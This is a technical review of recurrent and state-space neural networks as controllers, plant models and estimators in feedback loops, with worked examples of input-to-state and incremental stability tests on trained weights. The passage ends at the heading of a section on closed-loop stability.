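# Assessing the Dependability of Recurrent and Other Dynamical Neural Models in Control Loops

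## Neural models with memory and the loops they control

A neural model with memory is a neural network that carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Engineers use such models in feedback control, which steers a physical system by repeatedly measuring it, comparing the measurement with a target and correcting the difference, many times a second if necessary. The physical system, such as an aircraft, reactor or robot, is called the plant, and the device that chooses the correction is called the controller. They form a closed loop because the controller's output is the plant's input, and the sensor measurements of the plant are the controller's input. A mistake by the controller therefore affects its later actions, because the wrong action moves the plant and the next action is based on measurements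 of the moved plant.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the plant by a pair of equations that, apart from the choice of letters, read

x⁺ = f(x, u, d),  y = g(x, n)

where x is the state of the plant (positions, speeds, temperatures), u the control action, d a disturbance such as a gust of wind, y the measurement and n the sensor noise. The superscript plus marks the value one step later. A controller without memory is a fixed rule that turns the present y, and perhaps a target, into u. A controller with memory has an update rule of its own,

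h⁺ = φ(h, y),  u = π(h)

so the loop has a joint state (x, h), and part of that state exists only as numbers in a computer.

Memory is common in controllers. The classical proportional-integral controller keeps a running sum of past errors, which is a hidden state with one entry. An engineer knows what that sum means, but the hidden state of a trained network generally has no physical meaning, and no sensor measures it, as Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*.

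Designers accept this because one measurement often fails to reveal the state of the plant. A photograph of a pendulum, for example, shows where it is but not which way it is swinging. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) gives the standard interpretation of h as a filter, which compresses the history of measurements and actions into an approximate probability distribution over the plant's possible states. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares controllers with and without recurrence on a simulated treatment task, over ten random seeds. All of them did well when the full state was visible. When measurements were incomplete and noisy, the memoryless controllers often improved and then got worse later in training, and the recurrent ones performed much better by the end. This is only one simulated task, but the result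 is what we would expect if h acts as a filter.

### How the memory updates

The common architectures differ mainly in the rule for computing h⁺. Below, v is the network's input (measurements if it is a controller, control actions if it models a plant) and o is its output.

The plain recurrent network mixes the old hidden state with the new input and squashes the result:

h⁺ = tanh(U·h + W·v + b)

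U and W are matrices of trained weights, b is a vector of offsets, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps every entry between −1 and 1. The training signal passes back through U once per time step and can shrink each time, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If each pass multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains after a hundred steps, and training can no longer link an output to an input that old.

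Two popular designs attack the problem with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from v and h. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU) the update is

h⁺ = z∘h + (1 − z)∘tanh(W·v + U·(f∘h) + b)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and z and f are gates. Where z is near 1 the old entry survives almost unchanged; where it is near 0 a new value takes its place. GRUs in control can be small: *Learning to control and predict light-driven electron-phonon dynamics* (2026) uses one with 20 units to steer a simulated quantum system, on the ground that two quantum states with identical measurements can respond differently later. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors, a cell c and an output h:

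c⁺ = f∘c + i∘tanh(W·v + U·h + b),  h⁺ = z∘tanh(c⁺)

The LSTM's gates f, i and z set how much of the cell state c is kept, how much new content is added and how much of the cell state is output. The update applies no squashing function to c itself, so its entries can grow well beyond 1. With f at 0.99 and the new content at its maximum of 1, an entry of c climbs towards 100. It then takes about 460 steps to fall back to 1, even if no new content is added.

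An echo state network has an update much like that of the plain network, with its own output fed back in:

h⁺ = σ(U·h + W₁·v + W₂·o)

where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The designer draws all the weights in this update at random, subject to a stability condition on the recurrent matrix, and never trains them. Training fits only the linear read-out that turns h into o, which is a least-squares problem with reliable solution methods.

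Networks fed with past inputs and outputs (NNARX, for neural nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous input) keep their memory as a plain list. A memoryless network η predicts the next measurement from the most recent ones and from the recent control actions:

y(k+1) = η(y(k), …, y(k−N+1), u(k), …, u(k−N))

At each step the newest values enter the list and the oldest drop out, so the engineer can always read the state. If the list holds real measurements, the model retains no information about values that have dropped out. To predict many steps ahead, however, the model has to fill the list with its own predictions, and an old error can then carry over from one prediction to the next.

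Neural differential equations work in continuous time: the network gives the rate of change of the hidden state, dh/dt = f(h, v, t). Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, start from this form and from an older one with a leak, dh/dt = −h/τ + f(h, v, t), in which h drifts back towards rest with time constant τ. Their liquid network lets f act on the leak too:

dh/dt = −(1/τ + f)·h + f·A

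with A a vector of trained parameters. The effective time constant becomes τ/(1 + τf). With τ = 1 second it is one second when f = 0 and a fifth of a second when f = 4, so the input controls how fast the memory fades. What runs on the computer, however, is a solver's discrete step, in this case

h(t+Δt) = (h + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f))

and a property of the differential equation is useful in practice only if it carries over to that step. A later variant, the closed-form continuous-time network, replaces the solver with an approximate formula, as *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) recounts in its comparison of liquid and recurrent networks.

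Learned state-space models return to the linear equations of classical control. The S4 model of Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, starts from dh/dt = A·h + B·v and converts it, for a step size Δ, into

h⁺ = Ā·h + B̄·v,  o = C·h⁺

With a single entry A = −1 and Δ = 0.1, Ā is about 0.905, so each step keeps about 90.5% of the old state. Because the update is linear, an input that is j steps old has weight C·Āʲ·B̄ in the output. This lets training process a whole sequence at once, while a controller runs the same model step by step. Nonlinear layers between the linear ones supply the rest of the model's expressive power.

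*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) makes Δ, B and C depend on the input, so that the model can retain some inputs and ignore others. The step size Δ then acts as a gate. With A = −1, the fraction of the old state that remains after one step is e^(−Δ), or 99% for Δ = 0.01 and 5% for Δ = 3. This makes the model's memory harder to assess, because a single matrix Ā no longer describes it.

In all these designs, the weights stay fixed after training and only the hidden state changes. A network whose weights keep changing during operation is harder to assess.

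### Controller, plant model, estimator

In their review *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) distinguish three jobs for a network in a control system: choosing the control action, modelling the plant, and estimating quantities from signals. They consider only networks without memory, but the division also applies to networks with memory, and an error has a different effect in each job.

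A network that acts as the controller drives the actuators. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a recurrent network with 2,084 parameters to fly quadrotors it had never flown. They trained 1,000 teacher policies, each on its own simulated quadrotor, and then trained the small network to imitate them all. It flew ten real machines, from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. With the same weights on every machine, the network adapted through its hidden state, which captured within milliseconds how the machine responded to commands. If the hidden state is wrong, the network issues commands suited to a different drone, and these reach the motors at the next step.

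A learned plant model affects the actuators only through another algorithm, usually model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an optimiser tries sequences of future actions on the model and selects the one that minimises an objective function while keeping the predictions within the limits. The controller applies the first action of that sequence and repeats the process at the next measurement. In *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026) use a Mamba network as the plant model. The resulting controller stabilised and steered two simulated plants and a physical laboratory rig, and did so better and faster than one using an LSTM.

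Prediction errors accumulate when a model feeds each prediction into the next. If a plant's deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and the model is off by 0.01 each time, the prediction is off by 0.26 after ten steps, compared with 0.02 for a plant that halves its deviations at each step. Cevaal and colleagues avoid this feedback by predicting the whole horizon in one pass. Restarting from each new measurement corrects part of the error, but the optimiser can still favour actions that the model wrongly predicts will perform well, and the plant can still exceed a temperature limit that the prediction respects. The controller also needs the model's hidden state h, which is usually reconstructed from the measurements by a separate algorithm called an observer, as Bonassi and colleagues describe. Until the observer converges, every plan starts from an incorrect state. NNARX models avoid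 this problem because their state is a list of known data.

Engineers can also use a learned plant model to plan a run in advance. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) reports a neural state-space model of the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. The team used the model to design ways to shut the plasma down, and the experiments showed statistically significant improvements in the current and energy at termination. An error in the model would affect the plan before the pulse begins, so the team sought trajectories that would avoid the instability limits with high probability across the model's uncertainties.

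An estimator, or virtual sensor, calculates a quantity that no instrument measures directly. Its errors are the hardest to notice. Suppose a virtual temperature sensor reads five degrees low and everything else works. The controller heats the plant until the estimate reaches the target, so the plant ends up five degrees too hot while every display looks right.

Some designs fall between these roles. In *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a recurrent network supplies parameters of the objective that a predictive controller minimises. If those parameters are wrong, the controller minimises the wrong objective even when its optimiser works correctly.

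### Dependability, and how a fault becomes a failure

The vocabulary for assessing dependability comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions. The original definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", which emphasizes justification. The second provides a criterion, under which a system is dependable if it avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. By this criterion, a dependable controller may fail occasionally, but someone must specify beforehand how often and how severely.

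Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to be repaired and modified. These attributes can conflict; for example, a drone that does not take off is safe but unavailable.

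Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error, and can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

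In a recurrent flight controller, the chain might start with a fault in the training data, which contained no flights with ice on the wings. The fault is dormant in summer. In winter, ice makes the aircraft respond sluggishly, and the hidden state settles on values that correspond to a heavier aircraft, which is an error. The network then commands too much elevator, which is a service failure. For the aircraft as a whole, that failure is a new fault, which the pilot or a backup system may still catch.

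Many errors never become failures because the system overwrites them first. In a memoryless network the next input overwrites the error, but in a network with memory the error lasts as long as the hidden state retains it, which can be hundreds of steps for the LSTM cell described above. The output may therefore go wrong long after the measurement that caused the error, when the current measurement is normal.

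### The one-unit loop

A loop small enough to work through by hand helps to keep these notions apart. Its plant and its controller each have a single number as their state:

x⁺ = a·x − h

h⁺ = tanh(w·h + b·x)

Here x is the plant's deviation from its target of zero, and h is the controller's memory. The controller applies the action −h, so a positive memory pushes x down. Without control, a is the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks in one step. The weights of the old memory and the measurement in the new memory are w and b. The tanh keeps the action between −1 and 1.

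| Setting | a | w | b | Plant without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | a deviation grows by 20% per step |
| B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | a deviation halves at each step |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | a deviation shrinks by 10% per step |

In setting A, starting from x = 1 and h = 0, the first step gives x = 1.2, because the memory h was still 0, and h = tanh(0.25) ≈ 0.245. The second step gives x = 1.44 − 0.245 ≈ 1.195 and h ≈ 0.399. The controller thus reacts one step late, as does any controller that has to compute before it acts.

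### Why tests of single inputs fall short

The usual way to test a network is to present an input and check the output. For a network without memory, this at least tests the right thing, because the output depends only on the input. In setting B, however, the controller's response to the measurement x = 0.5 also depends on its memory. If the memory is 0, it becomes 0.10; if it is 0.8, it becomes 0.75; and if it is −0.8, it becomes −0.65. The same measurement therefore leads to pushes of different strength and even opposite direction, and a table of inputs and outputs can't show why because it omits the memory.

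One could add the column and treat the hidden state as another input. This works for the one-unit loop, but for a GRU with 20 units, ten trial values per unit already make 10²⁰ combinations. Most of these will never occur in operation, and which ones do occur depends on the plant, so the list of relevant tests depends on the closed loop. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in ordinary software. They call most of the faults left in large programs "elusive" because only rare and complex combinations of internal state and outside requests activate them.

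Even a complete table of a model's single-step outputs would not show how the loop behaves over many steps. Fink and colleagues distinguish static properties, which relate one input to one output, from temporal properties, which concern whole sequences of states. Their example of a safety requirement, that a temperature must never exceed 60 °C, is temporal. A deviation that grows by 1% per step looks harmless in any one-step test, but after a thousand steps it is about 21,000 times as large.

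Standard test scores can also leave out the first steps of a run, when memory matters most. When Bonassi and colleagues train and score a recurrent plant model, they start it from a random hidden state and discard the first steps, the "washout" period, because the output there still depends on the arbitrary start. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, and it loses little in the long run if the network is incrementally input-to-state stable, which means that two runs with similar inputs end up close together whatever their starting states. Plain input-to-state stability, under which bounded inputs keep the state bounded, does not guarantee this convergence. A controller that takes over in mid-flight has no washout period, so Eschmann and colleagues switched their policy on in mid-air and recorded how it recovered. They also ran it for longer than the sequences it had trained on, since recurrent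 networks are known to be hard to train on sequences of more than 100 to 200 steps, which is one to two seconds at a hundred updates per second.

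## Stability of the network on its own

Engineers study a network on its own by opening the control loop. The network then receives an external input sequence instead of measurements influenced by its own actions, and the analysis covers only how its hidden state responds. A stable network does not guarantee a stable loop, but the standard designs for observers and predictive controllers around a recurrent model rely on a stability property of that model, so it matters which property the network has.

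### Five properties

"Stable" has at least five meanings in this literature. The oldest, Lyapunov stability, concerns a resting state, a value of h that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant. The resting state is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that any run starting within δ of it stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if nearby runs also converge to it. These definitions apply to one constant input at a time, and the region from which runs converge may be very small.

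Input-to-state stability (ISS) brings in inputs that vary. A network is ISS if every run satisfies

‖h(k)‖ ≤ β(‖h(0)‖, k) + γ(max ‖v‖)

at every step k. Here ‖h‖ is the size of the hidden state, for example its largest entry in absolute value, and the maximum runs over the inputs so far. The function β increases with the size of the start and falls to zero as k grows. The function γ increases from γ(0) = 0. The first term is thus the fading trace of the start, and the second is a ceiling that depends on the largest input. With zero input the state has to go to zero, so a bounded state is not enough for ISS. Trained networks usually have constant offsets and come to rest somewhere other than zero. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, deal with this by adding a third term for the size of the offsets, as if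 they were one more input.

Incremental ISS (δISS) compares two runs, a and b:

‖h_a(k) − h_b(k)‖ ≤ β(‖h_a(0) − h_b(0)‖, k) + γ(max ‖v_a − v_b‖)

If the inputs are equal, the second term vanishes and the runs converge. In their survey of recurrent networks for control, Bonassi and colleagues note that each constant input to a δISS network leads to a single resting state, and that γ limits how far a perturbed input, even a malicious one, can push the state. A δISS network that rests at zero under zero input is also ISS, because any run can be compared with the one that stays at zero.

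Contraction is a statement about equal inputs only, but it fixes the rate:

‖h_a(k) − h_b(k)‖ ≤ C·λᵏ·‖h_a(0) − h_b(0)‖,  with λ < 1

The echo state property, named after echo state networks, is the same condition without the exponential rate. Runs with the same inputs eventually converge, so the present state depends only on the input history.

Small examples separate each pair. In the table, sign(v) is 1 for positive v, −1 for negative v and 0 for zero.

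| Update | Lyapunov stable at h = 0 | ISS | δISS | Contraction | Echo state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h⁺ = h + v | yes | no | no | no | no |
| h⁺ = tanh(2·v·h) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| h⁺ = tanh(h + v) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| h⁺ = 0.5·h + sign(v) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| h⁺ = tanh(0.5·h + v) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first update computes the running sum in a proportional-integral controller. Without input the sum does not change, but a constant input of 0.01 raises it from 0 to 10 in a thousand steps.

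In the second, the input multiplies the memory, much as a gate does. Inputs below 0.25 at least halve the memory at each step, and for larger inputs the tanh keeps it below 1. Together, these two properties are enough for ISS. However, under a constant input of 1, runs that start at 0.1 and −0.1 settle at 0.96 and −0.96 respectively, so they never converge to each other.

Under the third update, the effect of the starting value fades, but more and more slowly. With zero input, the memory takes about 150 steps to fall from 1 to 0.1 and about 15,000 more to reach 0.01, so no exponential rate fits the decay.

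The fourth network halves the distance between two runs at each step if their inputs agree. But constant inputs of 0.001 and −0.001 lead to memories of 2 and −2, and both ISS and δISS rule out such a large effect from such a small input. Networks with smooth activation functions cannot jump this way. Contraction does imply δISS if each step shrinks the distance between runs with the same input by a fixed factor and the update changes at most in proportion to the change in input.

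### The one-unit controller

The controller of the one-unit loop is h⁺ = tanh(w·h + b·x), with x now an arbitrary input. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so for equal inputs the distance between two memories shrinks at least by the factor w per step. In settings A and C, with w = 0.5, it at least halves, and a memory error of 0.8 is below 0.001 after ten steps. For unequal measurements the same reasoning gives

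|h_a(k) − h_b(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ·|h_a(0) − h_b(0)| + 2b·max |x_a − x_b|

which is the δISS formula with both functions written out. In setting A, where b = 0.25, a sensor that reads 0.1 too high shifts the memory by at most 0.05 in the long run.

Setting B, with w = 1.1, behaves differently. With x = 0 the memory has resting states near 0.50 and −0.50, both asymptotically stable, and an unstable one at 0. A start at 0.01 ends up near 0.50 and a start at −0.01 near −0.50. The memory is always between −1 and 1, yet the controller has none of the other four properties. It can still lose its memory under some inputs. If the measurement stays at a constant value larger than about 0.10 in either direction, one of the two stable resting states disappears, and every start leads to the same place. Below that value the sign of an old memory can persist indefinitely. A test with large measurements would therefore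 suggest that the network forgets, and a test with small ones would show that it doesn't. (What setting B does inside the loop is a matter for the next section.)

### A test on the weights of an LSTM

For a network with hundreds of cells, researchers use inequalities on the trained weights that imply ISS or δISS, because nobody can trace the resting states by hand. The ISS test of De Carli and colleagues for a single-layer LSTM is short enough to derive in full.

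The derivation uses the infinity norm ‖U‖, the largest row sum of absolute values, to measure the size of a matrix U. Multiplying a vector by U scales its largest absolute entry by at most ‖U‖.

The first step puts a ceiling on each gate. Engineers scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1. The entries of h stay in that range too if they start there, since h⁺ is a gate times a tanh. The forget gate is f = σ(W_f·v + U_f·h + b_f), with σ the same S-shaped function as before, so

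f ≤ F = σ(‖W_f  U_f  b_f‖) < 1

with the three blocks side by side in one matrix. The input gate i and the output gate z have ceilings I and Z of the same form.

The second step bounds the cell state, c⁺ = f∘c + i∘tanh(W·v + U·h + b). Because tanh never enlarges its argument,

‖c⁺‖ ≤ F·‖c‖ + I·(‖U‖·‖h‖ + ‖W‖·‖v‖ + ‖b‖)

The hidden state h⁺ = z∘tanh(c⁺) satisfies ‖h⁺‖ ≤ Z·‖c⁺‖, which is smaller still.

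For the third step, let s be the larger of ‖c‖ and ‖h‖, and let q = F + I·‖U‖. The two bounds combine into s⁺ ≤ q·s + I·(‖W‖·‖v‖ + ‖b‖). If q < 1, repeating this k times gives

s(k) ≤ qᵏ·s(0) + I·(‖W‖·max ‖v‖ + ‖b‖)/(1 − q)

This is the ISS formula, with its extra term for the offset. The condition is therefore

F + I·‖U‖ < 1

and a network with several layers passes if each layer does.

As an example, suppose a single-cell LSTM has three gates, each with input weight 0.5, memory weight 0.3 and offset 0.2. Its new content has W = 0.5, U = 0.3 and no offset. Each gate's weights and offset add up to 1, so F = I = Z = σ(1) ≈ 0.731. Then q = 0.731 + 0.731·0.3 ≈ 0.950, and the cell passes.

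It would have failed the first published test of this kind. *LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019) used the sum of all absolute entries of c and h as a Lyapunov function, a measure of size that shrinks from step to step apart from the contribution of the input. The test required both (1 + Z)·F < 1 and (1 + Z)·I·‖U‖₁ < 1, where ‖U‖₁ is the largest column sum. Z is at least 0.5, because it is σ of a non-negative number, so the first condition forces F below two thirds. An LSTM that passes must therefore lose at least a third of its cell content at every step, which is odd for an architecture meant for long memory.

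A later condition is F + Z·I·‖U‖₂ < 1, where ‖U‖₂ is the largest factor by which U can lengthen a vector. De Carli and colleagues attribute this condition to *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* by Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019). Terzi and colleagues also derived a δISS condition. They used it to design an observer whose estimate provably converges to the network's true state, and a predictive controller with a stability proof, which they ran on a simulated pH reactor.

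### Incremental stability, and the GRU

Comparing two runs of an LSTM is harder because their gates differ too. A gap in h changes the forget gate by up to a quarter of ‖U_f‖ times the gap, a quarter being the steepest slope of σ, and this change multiplies whatever the cell has stored. The stored content in turn has the ceiling c̄ = I·R/(1 − F), where R = tanh(‖W  U  b‖) is the ceiling on new content. The gaps in c and h after one step are then no larger than the old gaps multiplied by the matrix with rows

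(F, α)  and  (Z·F, Z·α + ¼·tanh(c̄)·‖U_z‖)

where α = I·‖U‖ + ¼·c̄·‖U_f‖ + ¼·R·‖U_i‖. The norms in this test are 2-norms, except in the ceilings. The LSTM is δISS if the spectral radius of this matrix, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) turns the eigenvalue condition into an explicit inequality on the weights.

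For GRUs the conditions come from Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*. A GRU mixes its old state with new content in the proportions z and 1 − z, so its entries can never leave the range from −1 to 1 once inside it, whatever the weights. ISS requires in addition that the start fade, and for this it is enough that

F·‖U‖ < 1

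Without input or offset, the new content is then smaller than the old state, and so is any mixture of the two. With F = 0.731 the recurrent weight U of a one-unit GRU may be as large as 1.37, compared with 0.37 in the LSTM test when F = I = 0.731. For δISS, with the state starting between −1 and 1, the sufficient condition is

‖U‖·(F + ¼·‖U_f‖) < 1 − ¼·‖U_z‖·(1 + R)/(1 − Z)

The fraction on the right becomes large when the update gate z can come close to 1, where a GRU retains its memory. A single unit with the weights of the example cell satisfies the condition, with 0.24 on the left and 0.54 on the right. Raising the offset of its update gate from 0.2 to 2.2 gives Z = 0.95 and a right-hand side of −1.6, which no choice of U can satisfy. The condition fails because the gate both retains the memory and depends on it. If U_z is zero, Z can be arbitrarily close to 1.

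### Checking after training, or training with a penalty

The simplest use of these inequalities is to insert the weights of a finished network, which takes a few sums. A network that has trained freely will usually fail. The alternative is to include the condition in training, but common training software has no facility for constraints. Researchers therefore add a penalty to the prediction error:

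loss = prediction error + ρ·max(F + I·‖U‖ − 1 + m, 0)

The penalty is zero when the condition holds by at least the margin m. Otherwise, it pushes the weights back toward meeting that margin. De Carli and colleagues set both ρ and m to 0.05.

Penalising violations of the stability condition does not guarantee that the trained network satisfies it, since the optimiser may reach weights that violate it slightly but fit the data better. De Carli and colleagues check the condition every 25 iterations and keep a set of weights only if it satisfies the condition and improves the validation error. Bonassi and colleagues likewise stop training their GRU only once every layer satisfies its condition. For the five-cell LSTM of 2019, a general-purpose optimiser could impose the inequalities directly. Recurrent equilibrium networks instead build the bound into the architecture, so that any choice of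 weights satisfies it.

### What the condition costs in accuracy

Four published case studies show how well networks predict under such a condition. "Fit" is a percentage, where 100 is perfect prediction. Its definition differs between papers, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Plant | Network | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassi and colleagues, GRU | four water tanks, simulated | 3 layers of 7 units | fit 97.05% | fit 97.21% |
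| De Carli and colleagues | industrial shrink tunnel, measured | LSTM, layers of 88, 33 and 68 units | highest median fit | lower median fit |
| Bonassi and colleagues, LSTM | pH neutralisation, simulated | 5 cells | fit 98% | not reported |
| Yoshihara and colleagues | two water tanks, simulated | LSTM | larger error, faster recovery | smaller error, slower recovery |

The four-tank study is the cleanest comparison, though it covers only one network of each kind. Two GRUs with the same structure, one trained to meet the δISS condition and one unconstrained, predicted two water levels from two pump flows over five test sequences. The constrained GRU's fit was 0.16 percentage points lower, and its training took 640 passes through the data instead of 383. The condition requires a value below zero, and the unconstrained GRU's value was above 3,000. Bonassi and colleagues conclude that the condition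 does no harm when the plant has the same property. They had checked beforehand that the tanks have it, using 2,000 random simulations.

De Carli and colleagues modelled a machine that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. Their models predicted twelve temperatures from seven inputs, such as heater settings and fan frequency, using data from twelve experiments of 2 to 7.5 hours each. The LSTM and GRU with the stability condition fitted better than the same networks without it, and all four fitted better than a physics-based model with 74 parameters. They suggest that promoting stability helps a network generalise. That may be right, but the evidence is thin because the test set was a single experiment. They also tuned the layer sizes and learning rate for training with the penalty and reused them without it, which puts the unconstrained networks at a disadvantage.

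*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) penalised the spectral radius of the δISS matrix unless it was below 1 − ε. In the two-tank study, which shows the trade-off most clearly, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 tended to make the network recover faster from a disturbed input but predict less accurately. All four plants settle by themselves, so the table provides no evidence about plants that do not.

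### Why stable networks fail the tests

Each inequality is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and the GRU that missed by 3,000 may well be stable. The bounds are loose partly because the derivation assumes that every gate takes its worst value at every moment, in all cells at once. It also uses norms, which discard signs, so contributions that cancel in the network add up in the bound. Offsets lose their signs too. For example, a forget gate with offset −3 and other weights adding up to 1 can never open further than σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, but the derivation gives a ceiling F of σ(4) ≈ 0.98.

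For networks without gates, a better test exists. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a generic class of recurrent neural networks*, treat updates of the form h⁺ = f(A·h + B·v), which include the plain recurrent network and, after some rewriting, echo state networks and shallow NNARX models. If no activation function is steeper than 1, the network is δISS whenever a matrix P exists with positive eigenvalues such that

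AᵀPA − P has only negative eigenvalues

and P has no off-diagonal entries in the rows and columns of nonlinear units. This keeps the signs in A and lets the entries of P weight the units differently. One of their examples has the recurrent matrix with rows (0.4178, −0.8544) and (0.8199, 0.3573). An older test, which replaces every entry by its absolute value, yields a spectral radius of 1.225 and fails. With P = diag(1.2122, 1.2657) the new test passes. They also prove that it accepts every echo state network and every shallow NNARX model that two earlier norm tests accept. For the one-unit controller it reduces to |w| < 1, which is almost exact; it misses only the borderline cases, such as w = 1, which is δISS but not contracting.

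LSTMs and GRUs fall outside this class because their gates multiply the state. The two improvements of 2025 both concern the LSTM but differ in kind. The infinity-norm condition of De Carli and colleagues is mainly a simplification. It does not involve the output gate, so the penalty depends on fewer weights, which they expect to make training steadier. The proof also gives β and γ explicitly. The condition does not accept more networks in general. If U in the example cell rises from 0.3 to 0.45, the 2-norm condition still holds, at 0.97, but the infinity-norm condition fails, at 1.06. In larger networks either norm can be the larger one, so neither test accepts every network that the other accepts.

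Yoshihara and colleagues enlarge the set of networks that pass. The earlier δISS test computes the gate ceilings by allowing entries of h to be as large as 1. But those ceilings imply a smaller limit on h, Z·tanh(c̄). Using this limit lowers the gate ceilings, which lowers the limit on h again. Each round produces a smaller spectral radius and a smaller invariant set, a set of states that the network never leaves once inside. They also keep the sign of the gate offsets. In the example cell, the first limit on h is 0.69 instead of 1. The spectral radius falls from 1.048 to 0.998 after one round and settles near 0.989, so the cell fails the old test but passes the new one. On 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds lowered the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then passed. The improvement was much smaller on the trained two-tank model, where they measured it by the estimated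 recovery time. The network has to start inside the smaller set, but this is no obstacle in practice because LSTMs usually start from zero.

### Must a dependable network forget?

Forgetting is useful first because the initial h is arbitrary, and its effect fades after the washout period if the network forgets. Bonassi and colleagues point out in their survey that, for the same reason, a copy of a δISS model fed with the same inputs converges to the original from any start and can serve as its observer. A network that forgets also recovers from a sensor glitch, returning to the state it would have had anyway. Yoshihara and colleagues define the recovery time as the number of steps, once the inputs are normal again, until the output stays within a chosen tolerance of the undisturbed run, and they compute an upper limit on it from the weights alone.

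Forgetting also limits how long test sequences need to be. In the one-unit controller with w = 0.5, everything that happened more than 20 steps ago can change the present memory by at most 2·0.5²⁰, or about 0.000002. Tests that cover all input sequences of length 20 would therefore cover all histories to that accuracy. No such cut-off exists for w = 1.1. "Stable recurrent models" (Miller and Hardt, 2019) is an early source of conditions on the weights of recurrent networks that ensure stability. The later tests for LSTMs and GRUs also check for stability, and they take inputs into account.

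The objection is that this network gives up long-term memory. By the same calculation, a memoryless network that reads the last 20 measurements could match its output to within 0.000002. Some tasks require information from before any fixed window, such as whether a valve has already opened. With w = 1.1 and small inputs, the one-unit controller can store that bit as the sign of h for as long as necessary. Yoshihara and colleagues expect their constraint to reduce accuracy more on tasks that depend more on long-term memory, and they warn that applying it to an unstable system can be counterproductive.

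For learned plant models, the survey by Bonassi and colleagues sensibly recommends enforcing ISS or δISS only if the plant itself behaves that way. For example, a ball on a track with two hollows can rest in either. A δISS model has only one resting state per constant input, so it cannot represent both, however much data it trains on.

Part of the objection applies to the tests, not to forgetting itself. A memory that keeps 99.9% of its content per step is contracting, yet it takes about 700 steps to lose half its content, which is long enough for many tasks. The 2019 LSTM test would reject this memory because the test caps the forget gate at two thirds.

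For controllers, though, the objection applies even when forgetting is slow. A proportional-integral controller removes a lasting error because its running sum keeps growing until the error is zero. If the sum leaks, keeping only 90% of its value per step, and the plant needs a constant action of 1 equal to the sum, an error of 0.1 must remain to sustain that action. Keeping 99.9% reduces the remaining error to 0.001 but does not eliminate it. The exact integrator, h⁺ = h + v, is the first row of the table above and fails four of the five properties. It can still be part of a stable loop, because the plant's response changes the sign of the error and brings the sum back.

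## Stability of the closed loop

A closed loop is stable if the plant's state x and the controller's memory h both return to rest after a disturbance. The analysis therefore covers the joint state (x, h).

### Stable parts and stable wholes

For small deviations, tanh(v) is approximately v, so the one-unit loop is nearly linear. Each step multiplies the pair (x, h) by the matrix with rows (a, −1) and (b, w), and small deviations decay to zero if its spectral radius is below 1. In settings A, B and C the eigenvalues are complex, so the spectral radius is √(a·w + b).

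| Setting | Plant alone | Controller alone | Spectral radius of the loop | Loop from distant starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unstable | δISS | 0.92 | diverges beyond x = ±5 |
| B | stable | unstable rest state at 0 | 0.87 | always returns |
| C | stable | δISS | 0.81 | always returns |
| C with b = 0.8 | stable | δISS | 1.12 | oscillates forever |

In the last row, two stable parts form an unstable loop. The plant is the same as in setting C, and the controller still loses at least half its memory at each step, but it now reacts four times as strongly to the measurement. Because it also reacts one step late, it is still pushing x down after x has fallen below zero. Small deviations grow by about 12% per step until the tanh limits the action, and then x swings between about −1 and 1 about every seven steps.

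Setting B shows the reverse. When the controller runs alone, its memory h settles near 0.50 or −0.50 and stays there, but in the loop it cannot. A memory of 0.50 pushes the plant state x below zero, and the negative measurement then reduces the memory. Starting from x = 0 and h = 0.50, the memory falls to 0.05 in five steps and changes sign at the sixth.

### Setting A and its region of attraction

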